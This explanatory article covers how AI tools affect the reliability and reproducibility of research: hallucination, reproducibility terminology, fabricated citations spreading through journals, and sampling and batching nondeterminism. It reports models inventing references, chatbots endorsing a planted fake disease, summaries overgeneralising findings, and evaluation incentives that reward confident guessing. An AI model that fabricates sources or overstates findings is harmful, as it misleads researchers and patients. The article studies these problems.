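# Reliability and reproducibility requirements for AI tools in scientific research

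## What reliability and reproducibility mean when a model does part of the research

The reliability of an AI tool is how often it answers correctly, and whether it still does so when the task is repeated or slightly changed. A study is reproducible if someone else can use its data, code and settings to get the same results. Scientists worried about reproducibility long before generative AI, often because authors did not share their data or code. Generative models can do some of the reading, measuring and calculating in a study, but they add new problems because they can give different answers to the same question, and their false answers are as fluent as their true ones.

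### How a model produces text

The tool is usually a large language model (LLM), which generates text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is; at zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Developers first train the model on a huge body of existing text so that its probabilities match what people tend to write, then train it further to follow instructions.

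No step in this loop checks facts. As Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev explain in *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (2026), the same mechanism produces accurate and invented content in equally confident wording, so readers can't tell from the wording whether an answer is accurate. Many assistants can now search the web or run code, which helps, but a model can still misread a source it finds.

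Bad training text causes some of a model's errors, but *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proved that errors arise even when the training text contains none. A model can learn the patterns in spelling and grammar, but birthdays follow no such pattern. In a simplified setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training reduces such errors, but most tests of models give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January,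 but the true date is in autumn.

Models differ enormously in how often they give an answer when none exists. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 microbes that do not exist and told them that "NA" was an acceptable reply. About a third of the answers classified the imaginary species anyway. The best model did this 0.5% of the time and the worst 92%.

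### Four roles in one study

*Opportunities and challenges of generative AI in the research lifecycle* (Sadeghi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) covers the use of AI from the first idea for a project to systems that run one from end to end. Most of the uses that affect a study's findings fall into four roles: finding and summarising literature, labelling or measuring data, choosing and running analyses, and carrying out the whole study. How much a model's mistake matters depends a good deal on the role. In an invented example, a researcher who wants to know whether the tone of company reports predicts later profits has 5,000 annual reports and each company's profit for the following year.

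She might begin by asking a model what earlier work has found. The reply may include a paper that doesn't exist, or a real paper with a finding it never reported. Such errors would make her introduction wrong, but they would affect her estimate only if she used something from the summary in her study design, such as a "standard" cut-off for calling a report optimistic. Readers can check this kind of output fairly easily by looking up the papers.

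Next, to measure tone, she has the model score every report from 1 (gloomy) to 5 (upbeat). This is annotation, which means assigning labels or scores to texts so that they can be counted and analysed. The model's 5,000 scores are now her evidence. Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, in *Randomness in large language models*, list classification, annotation, information extraction and numerical scoring as the typical ways researchers now generate data with models. The measuring instrument in such a study consists of the model version, the prompt, the settings and the rule that turns the model's reply into a score. Any labelling errors carry over into the statistics.

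In the third role, the model writes the analysis. It may decide whether to leave out banks, whether to adjust for company size, and whether to compare companies with each other or with their own past. Each decision can change the estimate. Auslander (2026), in *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs*, likewise warns computational biologists that outputs can directly become the analytical decisions and interpretations that determine a conclusion. These decisions are harder to spot than an invented reference, because a line of code that drops loss-making companies runs without an error and looks much the same whoever wrote it.

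Finally, the researcher could hand the whole project to an AI agent, a model that works in steps on its own, running code and using tools. The agent would find the reports, write the scoring prompt, run the regression and draft the paper. Mistakes can then build on each other. If the agent misreads a cut-off in an article and uses it as the scoring rule, the error carries into the data, and the researcher may not see any of the work until the agent has produced a finished table.

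### Two words with opposite meanings

Most discussion of whether such a study holds up uses the words "reproducible" and "replicable". *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a National Academies report requested by the US Congress, gives each word one meaning. Reproducibility, or computational reproducibility, is getting consistent results from the same input data with the same computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability is getting consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data. Someone could reproduce the tone study by rerunning it on the same 5,000 reports, or replicate it by collecting other reports, perhaps from later years or another country, to address the same question.

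The committee expected a rerun to return exactly the same numbers in many cases, provided the original researchers had shared enough. For some questions, it accepted a range of variation, and it named artificial intelligence among the areas where the limits of that range were still a matter for research. It did not expect a replication to return the same numbers, because new data bring new uncertainty.

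Some researchers swap these terms. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces "reproducible research" to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who from about 1990 required his Stanford students to set up their theses so that a single command rebuilt the figures. Epidemiologists later reserved "replication" for independent studies with new data. A 2009 machine learning workshop paper swapped the two terms with little explanation, and others copied it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results hold up on a rerun, adopted the swapped meanings in 2016. It reversed them in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) to match the rest of science.

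The confusion persists in work on language models. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) use "replicability" for what the Academies call reproducibility, and vice versa, as they acknowledge in a footnote. They also add a useful third term, robustness. A finding is robust if it still holds when the researcher keeps the same data but changes the model, its version or the prompt.

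### What a rerun has to match

The Academies' definition requires "consistent" results. When a study uses a model, that could mean identical output, the same distribution of outputs, or the same scientific conclusion.

Identical output is the strictest standard. A second researcher would have to obtain the same 5,000 tone scores and the same estimate to the last decimal. Asking the model again will often fail to achieve this because, as Coqueret and colleagues note, outputs can vary between requests even when the prompt and visible settings stay the same, for reasons ranging from deliberate sampling to numerical rounding. Researchers usually get around this by storing the model's original output. The replication package (the data, code and instructions that accompany a paper) for *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) contains complete transcripts of the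 agents' work, and its scripts rebuild the tables with no new paid calls to a model. Running the agents again requires commercial access or suitable hardware. The reproducibility statement in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) makes the same distinction between using the stored measurements to reproduce the paper's numbers and using the protocol and code to repeat the study on new models. Stored output lets an outsider check every step from the scores to the published table, but not whether the model would score the reports the same way again.

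The second standard addresses that question. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera treat each run of a model as one draw from a distribution. When they labelled political advertisements three times with Gemma 4, its F1 scores were 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.) They would count a rerun as successful if its results fall within margins fixed beforehand, for instance two standard deviations either side of the original mean, with similar margins for the spread, disagreement on single items and the final estimates. The original researcher therefore has to run the model several times to estimate the distribution that a rerun should match.

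*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), which used ten runs for each combination of model, setting and prompting strategy, argues that data analysis differs from programming because it is not necessarily enough for a model to reach a particular conclusion once. If tone predicts profits in one run out of ten, the results of the other nine also matter. In programming, it is often reasonable to stop at the first run that works, and a common test of models counts a success if any one of several attempts produces correct code.

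The width of these distributions depends on the task. *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models* (Wang and Wang, 2025) is the closest real study to the tone study. It ran five finance and accounting tasks 50 times each on OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. When the models identified forward-looking statements, over 92% of sentences got the same label in all 50 runs. Earnings forecasts varied much more. In a simulation based on the varying length of model-written summaries, 97.35% of statistical inferences were still correct, and the errors split almost evenly between false positives (an effect reported where there is none) and false negatives (a real effect missed). This is reassuring about random variation in length, but less so about a subtler quantity like tone. Alex Kim, in an undated abstract on financial research, is more pessimistic,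 saying that measures from a single run can produce unstable estimates and spurious significance.

The third standard requires only that the rerun support the same scientific claim. This is easier than matching the numbers, with or without AI. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had a model reanalyse the data of published studies. The model reached the original qualitative conclusion in 80% of cases but recovered the effect size to within 0.05 standard deviations in only 24%. In the studies that human reanalysts had also attempted, the human rates were 83% and 28%.

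But someone first has to define "the same conclusion". In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), AI agents reanalysed 324 papers under many combinations of reasonable choices. On average, 68% of the new estimates for a paper had the same sign as the published one, but only 25% supported the published claim, a measure that also depends on statistical significance. One could report either figure as the rate at which conclusions survive.

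Because the three standards are separate, the tone study can pass one and fail another. The numbers below are as invented as the study.

| Rerun of the tone study | Identical output? | Same distribution? | Same conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored scores, original code | Yes | Not tested | Yes |
| Fresh scores from the same model; 90 reports move by a point and the estimate barely changes | No | Yes | Yes |
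| Fresh scores again, but the p-value goes from 0.048 to 0.053 | No | Yes | No, if the claim was significance at the 5% level |
| Another company's model scores every report half a point higher | No | No | Yes, because the slope stays the same |
| Stored scores, but the analyst now drops loss-making companies and the effect vanishes | Yes, for the scores | Not tested | No |

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a case similar to the last row. It ranked eight model variants by how consistently they answered, but not all of the ranking held up in the paper's own audit. Several other results depended on undocumented choices, such as how long to wait before counting a slow model as unavailable. Such a choice can change a headline result even when the model outputs stay the same.

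Changing the model, as in the fourth row, is not always so harmless. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) measured the same earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, using models from several providers. The findings on sentiment, the paper's closest measure to tone, were fairly stable in sign and significance across providers, but the result for "management clarity" was significant because of a single provider. A researcher using only that provider could have rerun the study faithfully, matched the distribution each time, and still had a finding that the other models did not support.

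*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) describes an older scheme that also has three levels, in which a rerun matches the outcome, the analysis or only the interpretation. Under this scheme, a rerun can produce a different outcome and still support the same conclusion. When the research uses a language model, researchers also need to know how much the outcomes usually differ between runs.

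### Reproducible but wrong, correct but unrepeatable

A result can be reproduced exactly and still be wrong. The National Academies point out that if nobody notices an error in the code, a rerun may return the same wrong number. A model can cause the same problem even when the code has no bugs. If it scores the dry legal language of bank reports as pessimistic, it will do so in run after run, so the scores will agree almost perfectly and the estimate will be off by about the same amount each time. As Timoneda and Vallejo Vera put it, "Stability, however, is not accuracy." Setting the temperature to zero does not help, because if the wrong score is the most probable one, the software will pick it every time.

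High agreement between runs can also hide how hard a text is. Wang and Wang found that models agreed with themselves 96.8% to 98.3% of the time on sentences about which human experts clearly disagreed. Disagreement between two human coders would have warned the researcher that a sentence was ambiguous, whereas fifty matching labels from one model give no such warning. Researchers need to test accuracy separately, against expert labels or cases with a known answer. *Jagged competencies* distinguished agreement between runs from accuracy when it gave ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral the same prompts and texts over fifteen weeks, and it found that the three models differed markedly in how reliable and consistent they were.

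A result can also be correct but impossible to reproduce. Suppose tone really does predict profits and the model scored the reports well, but the researcher kept only the final table and the provider has since withdrawn the model. Work with human coders has long had a mild form of this problem. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera give the example of crowdsourced coding, where researchers can never recruit the identical workers again, although the workers' pooled labels come close to expert judgement. In 2019 the National Academies recommended that researchers share the intermediate results of steps that nobody can repeat exactly. If she had saved the model's 5,000 scores, others could at least check everything she did with them.

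A correct result may also fail to replicate. If the link between tone and profit holds only in ordinary times, a replication using reports from a recession year might not find it. The Academies therefore do not treat a single replication, failed or successful, as conclusive.

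## How false statements from models enter the scientific record

A wrong answer from a chatbot usually misleads one person, but if it gets into a published paper, it can mislead people for years, because researchers build on published findings and rarely check them again. Peer reviewers often don't check either. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) cites past reviews that found errors in about a quarter of the references in medical journals, which suggests that reviewers don't routinely look references up.

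### How a false statement travels

A false reference in a medical paper can pass into a systematic review, which pools the results of all the studies its authors can find on a question, and then into the clinical guidelines that doctors follow. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports an audit led by Maxim Topaz. Other papers had already cited some of the nonexistent works his team found, and some appeared in systematic reviews that inform patient care. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

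Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that later models may learn the false references that earlier ones generated, because developers often train models on open-access papers.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, traced a false statement through part of this loop. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how, in early 2024, her team invented bixonimania, a condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review), and included plenty of clues that it was fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the preprints states that it is made up. In April 2024, Microsoft's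 Copilot nevertheless described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. The first posts were so recent that the chatbots had probably found them by searching the web, not in their training text.

Doctors then repeated the claim in the journal *Cureus*. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, examined 250 patients in India with dark circles under the eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM). In a passage on screen time, they wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". *Cureus* had peer-reviewed the paper, and retracted it in March 2026. The following month, the preprint server withdrew one of the fake papers, *Bixonimania* by "Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep" (2024). Banchhor and colleagues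 may have found the fake research through a chatbot or an ordinary search, but they almost certainly did not read it.

### Counting references to papers that do not exist

People planted that falsehood deliberately. Models also generate false statements without such planting, and most of these are hard to count because someone has to check each one. Fabricated references are easier to count because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Zhao and colleagues therefore checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Three of the archives hold preprints: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

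They extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. They accepted close matches so that a misspelt title would not count as a nonexistent paper. This matched 95.1% of references. A language model then removed entries that probably weren't academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched. Extracting the titles again and repeating the search reduced that to 1.54%. Finally, they looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

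Some real references still fail all these checks because they are obscure or badly formatted. The share of references that failed was fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier level as their method's error rate and count only the excess. As a hypothetical example, if 1% of references failed every year before ChatGPT and 1.4% failed in 2025, they would attribute the extra 0.4% of references to models. This lets them estimate how many false references a large body of papers contains without deciding which ones are false.

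| Archive | Papers checked | References checked | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated hallucinated citations that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The sample has too few references to produce the last monthly figure, so that figure must be for the whole of PubMed Central. If the trends up to August continued through December, the four archives gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025.

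This method attributes any rise since 2022 to models, although other causes, such as paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers), could have contributed. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, note that the rise is consistent with the use of models but does not establish the cause of any single false citation. Zhao and colleagues found some further evidence of a link. They estimated from the wording of arXiv abstracts how heavily each field used models for writing, and fields with heavier use had more hallucinated citations (a correlation of 0.44). Individual papers with heavier use also had more. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release and well after researchers had started to use models for writing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay may reflect the later arrival of AI search and research assistants,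 which produce citations automatically.

In other ways the estimate is probably too low. The method checks only titles, so a real title with the wrong authors passes. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which confirmed 30 false references in computing education papers by hand, describes such a case. The title and venue were real, but the listed authors were all prominent researchers who had not written the paper. The Google Scholar step also accepts a title that several other papers have cited, so an invented paper would count as real if enough authors copied the reference from one another. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but appear in other papers' reference lists, so this problem is likely to get worse.

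Zhao and colleagues found that false references are spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few. On arXiv, the proportion of papers in which up to a tenth of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the proportion in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Most likely, a model suggests a mixture of real and invented papers, and the author keeps some of each without checking them all. An editor who looks up two or three references in a paper with so few false ones will probably find only real ones.

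Papers with false references tend to come from less experienced researchers. On arXiv, the last authors on these papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers, and about a third had published nothing. By 2025, they had caught up with their peers in the number of papers they published, so the people most likely to introduce false references were also producing papers much faster than before. Small teams had higher rates of false references than large ones.

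### Why the estimates differ

Two other counts from 2026 produced very different totals. Topaz's team, writing in *The Lancet*, audited about 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 in PubMed Central's open-access collection. When a reference's PubMed identifier, a number that points to one paper, led to a paper that didn't match the reference, they searched four databases for the cited title. They classed the reference as fabricated if none of the four had it. CIDRAP reports that they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 between 1 January and 18 February 2026.

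For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, took a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, from five large publishers and all subjects. The company's tool ranked these by risk, and the journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of those, 65 contained at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist, 22 had been flagged by mistake, and 13 were unclear. If the rate across the whole sample held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference.

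For 2025, *Nature* found invalid references in about 1.6% of publications, and Topaz's team found them in about 0.2%. The gap between Topaz and Zhao is even larger, although they used much the same archive. Zhao's rate for PubMed Central was 0.27% of references, which at about 51 references per paper is nearly 1,400 false references per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team counted 51 false references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025.

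Much of the difference probably comes from what each team could detect. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) notes that Topaz's team excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier, so the team could catch it only if the reference carried a wrong one. The team estimated that 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated, but, as Practical Neurology points out, it did not estimate how many it had missed. Its total is best read as a minimum. Zhao's estimate covers references with or without an identifier, but it assumes that the background error rate would have stayed the same without models. *Nature*'s count is also likely to be low, since the tool had flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked by hand. On the other hand, *Nature*'s analysis included conference papers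 and fields such as computer science, where researchers use models more.

Conference papers in computing show high rates of hallucinated citations. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with such citations at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Naddaf and Quill put the share of affected papers at 0.3% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. In the computing education papers, the number of false references at the largest conference rose from 3 in its 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

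Topaz's team put the usual time from submission to publication at 100 to 200 days, so papers from early 2026 mostly reflect the models of 2025. These figures therefore can't show whether the models of late 2026 invent fewer references.

### What authors, moderators and journals catch

Zhao and colleagues report that models fabricated 20% to 91% of the references they produced in experiments between 2023 and 2025, but fewer than 2% of the references in each of the four archives were fabricated. Authors remove many false references themselves, or use models for only a few of their citations.

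The next check is moderation. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. In August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. The moderators don't audit reference lists, so they presumably rejected the papers for other faults that tend to accompany false references. But an estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent citations passed moderation, because most were in papers that looked acceptable.

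Journals did little better at catching hallucinated references in the preprints they published. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Journals in the top tenth by impact had clearly lower rates and those in the bottom tenth clearly higher ones, but there was no consistent trend in between.

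Grounded AI's experience seems to contradict this. Its chief executive, Joe Shockman, told *Nature* that the company's tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers catch a large proportion. Both could be right, because Zhao and colleagues could only follow preprints that a journal eventually published. Any that journals rejected over their references would be missing. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Journals may reject the worst papers but rarely repair the reference lists of the rest. Publishers are now introducing automated checks and penalties for authors, but most of the papers in the counts predate these measures.

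### Errors that a citation check misses

A reference can also point to a real paper that doesn't support the sentence citing it. Zhao and colleagues believe this is more common than invented references, and nobody has a reliable way to detect it at scale. Someone has to read the cited paper and judge whether the claim goes beyond what the paper shows.

Such errors can arise from summaries. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example, who is studying the tone of company reports, asks a model to summarise a paper showing that optimistic reports preceded higher profits at 200 American manufacturers in the 1990s. If the summary says only that optimistic tone predicts profits, she may cite a real paper, with every detail of the reference correct, for a claim about companies in general.

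Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models overgeneralize findings. They collected ten models' summaries of abstracts and articles from leading journals, 4,900 in all, and checked whether each one dropped the limits on who or what a finding applied to, changed a past-tense result to the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation. In one case, the original reported that a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients and omitted the dose, the period and the comparison.

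Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. For some of the models, the table gives the number of summaries of the same abstracts that contained one, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
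| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The instruction to avoid inaccuracies made most models' summaries worse. Peters and Chin-Yee aren't sure why, but suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Most of the newer models they tested did worse than the older ones, perhaps because the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones. Setting the temperature to zero instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

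People overgeneralise too, so Peters and Chin-Yee also compared several models' summaries with those written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest of new research for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the original articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

Some of these changes would not mislead a reader. One summary counted as an overgeneralisation because it said coffee "does not" significantly increase a type of irregular heartbeat, where the original said it "did not". Many scientists would also write "does not". Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from the original wording and did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. They collected their last summaries in March 2025, and developers have since replaced all the models in the study.

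More recent tests of other models suggest that faithfulness to the source depends heavily on the task. For *SciZoom* (2026), two specialists checked 223 model-written statements of what machine learning papers had contributed. They judged 91.7% fully supported by the paper and none unsupported. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested summaries of clinical trials for different audiences, including patients, and scored them from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries averaged 2.73 for reporting statistics correctly but only 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims. A machine learning paper usually lists its own contributions, so a model can stay close to the text. Explaining a trial record to a patient requires paraphrasing and filling in background, which gives the model more chances to add something the record doesn't contain.

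Even a faithful summary can mislead if the model has seen only the abstract, as often happens when the full paper is behind a paywall. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a model rate how strongly each paper stated its main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section, where authors usually explain their doubts. A model that reads only abstracts will repeat the human authors' exaggeration.

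### Whether models belong in research

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue in *To protect science, we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators* (2023) that researchers should use a model only to transform reliable material they supply, such as notes or data, and not as a source of knowledge. For instance, a researcher could ask the model to turn notes into prose, then compare the result with the original notes. This should prevent most invented references, because the model would no longer be supplying any. It would do less about overgeneralised summaries, since Peters and Chin-Yee gave models the text to be summarised and most of them still broadened its conclusions.

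In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett argue that scientists who rely on AI may come to believe they understand more than they do. They also expect research to narrow towards the questions and methods that suit the tools, without scientists noticing. Both concerns would remain even if the tools made few mistakes. These predictions about scientists' behaviour will take years to test, but Zhao and colleagues found a possible sign of narrowing. Even the real references in papers with hallucinated citations favoured prominent authors more than the references in comparable papers did.

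Some groups have decided to avoid the tools as far as they can. AI Accountability Lab's *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026) makes non-use the default and requires members to justify any exception. The lab, which evaluates AI systems, questions how confident anyone can be in findings that depend on opaque commercial models that keep changing and that their owners may withdraw. It also objects to the technology's environmental harm and reliance on exploited labour. It accepts that a model might write code once the researcher has set the design, but strongly questions using one to generate hypotheses or synthesise findings. A computer science lab at the University at Buffalo opts out of using models for writing, brainstorming and developing methods because its members value those skills and think the tools interfere with them (*genai policy*, 2026).

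Others would allow much wider use as long as a person answers for the result. *Human Accountability and Responsibility Needed to Protect Scientific Integrity* (Korsen, 2024) describes five principles of human accountability for AI in research, which a group of experts published that year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Todd Gureckis, who runs a lab at New York University, takes a similar view. In *Lab AI Policy* (2026), which he drafted with the help of AI, he calls the models powerful tools that can speed up good science and help to catch errors, but can also introduce subtle bugs and fabricated evidence if researchers are careless.

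People less alarmed by false references point out that citation errors long predate language models, and that a false reference need not invalidate a finding. Naddaf and Quill describe a paper on the carbon emissions of dental practices that cited a garbled version of a preprint by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. Brett Duane, one of its authors, said that a model had suggested the reference and that it had no effect on the conclusions. The journal corrected the reference. Much of the paper that mentioned bixonimania could be defended in the same way. Its authors really had examined 250 patients, and their measurements didn't depend on the invented disease, but the journal retracted the paper.

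Cabanac doesn't accept this defence, and compares a paper with hallucinated citations to a plane with nonexistent bolts. Chris Graf, research-integrity director at Springer Nature, said that some authors can show that the rest of their paper is reliable, but that false references more often reflect wider problems with the content. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, agrees that inaccurate citations were common before generative AI, but considers references to nonexistent work a different problem.

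A false reference does the most damage in a literature review, where the cited papers are the evidence. Hosseini and the bioethicist David Resnik therefore propose treating nonexistent citations in reviews and bibliometric studies as research misconduct when they serve as data for the conclusions. Topaz's team found that the rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers.

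## Why the same prompt can return different answers

A model usually gives varying answers to the same question, even when its parameters have not changed and it computes next-token probabilities by a fixed procedure. This is partly because the software deliberately picks tokens at random. Researchers can turn that randomness off, but some variation remains because of the way servers do arithmetic.

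### Random choice by design

For each token in its vocabulary, a model first computes a raw score called a logit. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, the software then converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … + exp(zₖ / T)]

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and k is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Dividing by a small T widens the gaps between the logits, which concentrates the probability on the top token. A large T narrows the gaps and evens out the probabilities.

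Suppose the researcher studying the tone of company reports asks a model to score one report, and only three tokens have a real chance of being chosen: "4" with a logit of 2, "3" with a logit of 1 and "5" with a logit of 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of "4" is 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.665. The same logits give quite different probabilities at other temperatures.

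| Temperature | "4" | "3" | "5" | Chance that two runs give the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 51% |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 39% |

To choose a token, the software draws a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a draw below 0.665 gives "4", a draw between 0.665 and 0.910 gives "3", and a higher draw gives "5". The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that computes its whole sequence from a starting value called the seed. Two runs with the same seed and the same probabilities therefore produce the same text, even at a high temperature. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

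At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and picks the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. Many researchers use this setting because they expect identical answers.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, and they round after each calculation. The order of a sum can therefore change its result. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, give an extreme example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), using 1e20, which is a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

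- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

A computer evaluates (0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 as 0 because a standard floating-point number holds only about 16 digits, so the 0.1 is lost in rounding. It evaluates 0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) as 0.1 because the two large numbers cancel before it adds 0.1. The numbers inside a model are much closer in size, but each logit depends on a vast number of additions, and doing them in a different order can change its last few digits.

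The order of addition changes because a server usually groups requests that arrive together into a batch, which makes better use of the graphics processor (GPU). *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, divide up the work differently for different batch sizes. With only a few requests, much of the chip would be idle, so a kernel may split one long sum into pieces, add them up in parallel and then combine the subtotals. With many requests, the kernel can keep the chip busy while adding each sum straight through. The researcher's prompt might therefore get slightly different logits when the server is quiet than when it is busy, even though other users' text doesn't enter her calculation.

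Rounding differences usually don't change the output, because the most probable token stays the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and greedy decoding will then pick "butter". Every later token depends on the text so far, so the rest of the recipe may change too.

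Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes a model's top token. They ran the same texts through a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, first alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of the 32,640 points compared, or 0.19%. All 62 were near-ties, with less than 0.05 between the two highest logits, but only 4.4% of near-ties changed. The number format also mattered. In another comparison of the same size, the top token changed 320 times with bfloat16, which keeps few digits, 45 times with the more precise float16, and never with 32-bit numbers.

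These rates are low for a single token but add up over a long answer. If every token had an independent 0.19% chance of flipping, a one-token tone score would change for about 10 of the 5,000 reports, while a 500-token answer would contain at least one flip about 60% of the time. Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and then repeated them on a busy server. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched for all 512 tokens, but most answers diverged almost immediately after the first difference. A researcher who asks only for a score is therefore less exposed to this problem than one who asks the model to reason at length first, although two different chains of reasoning may still end in the same score.

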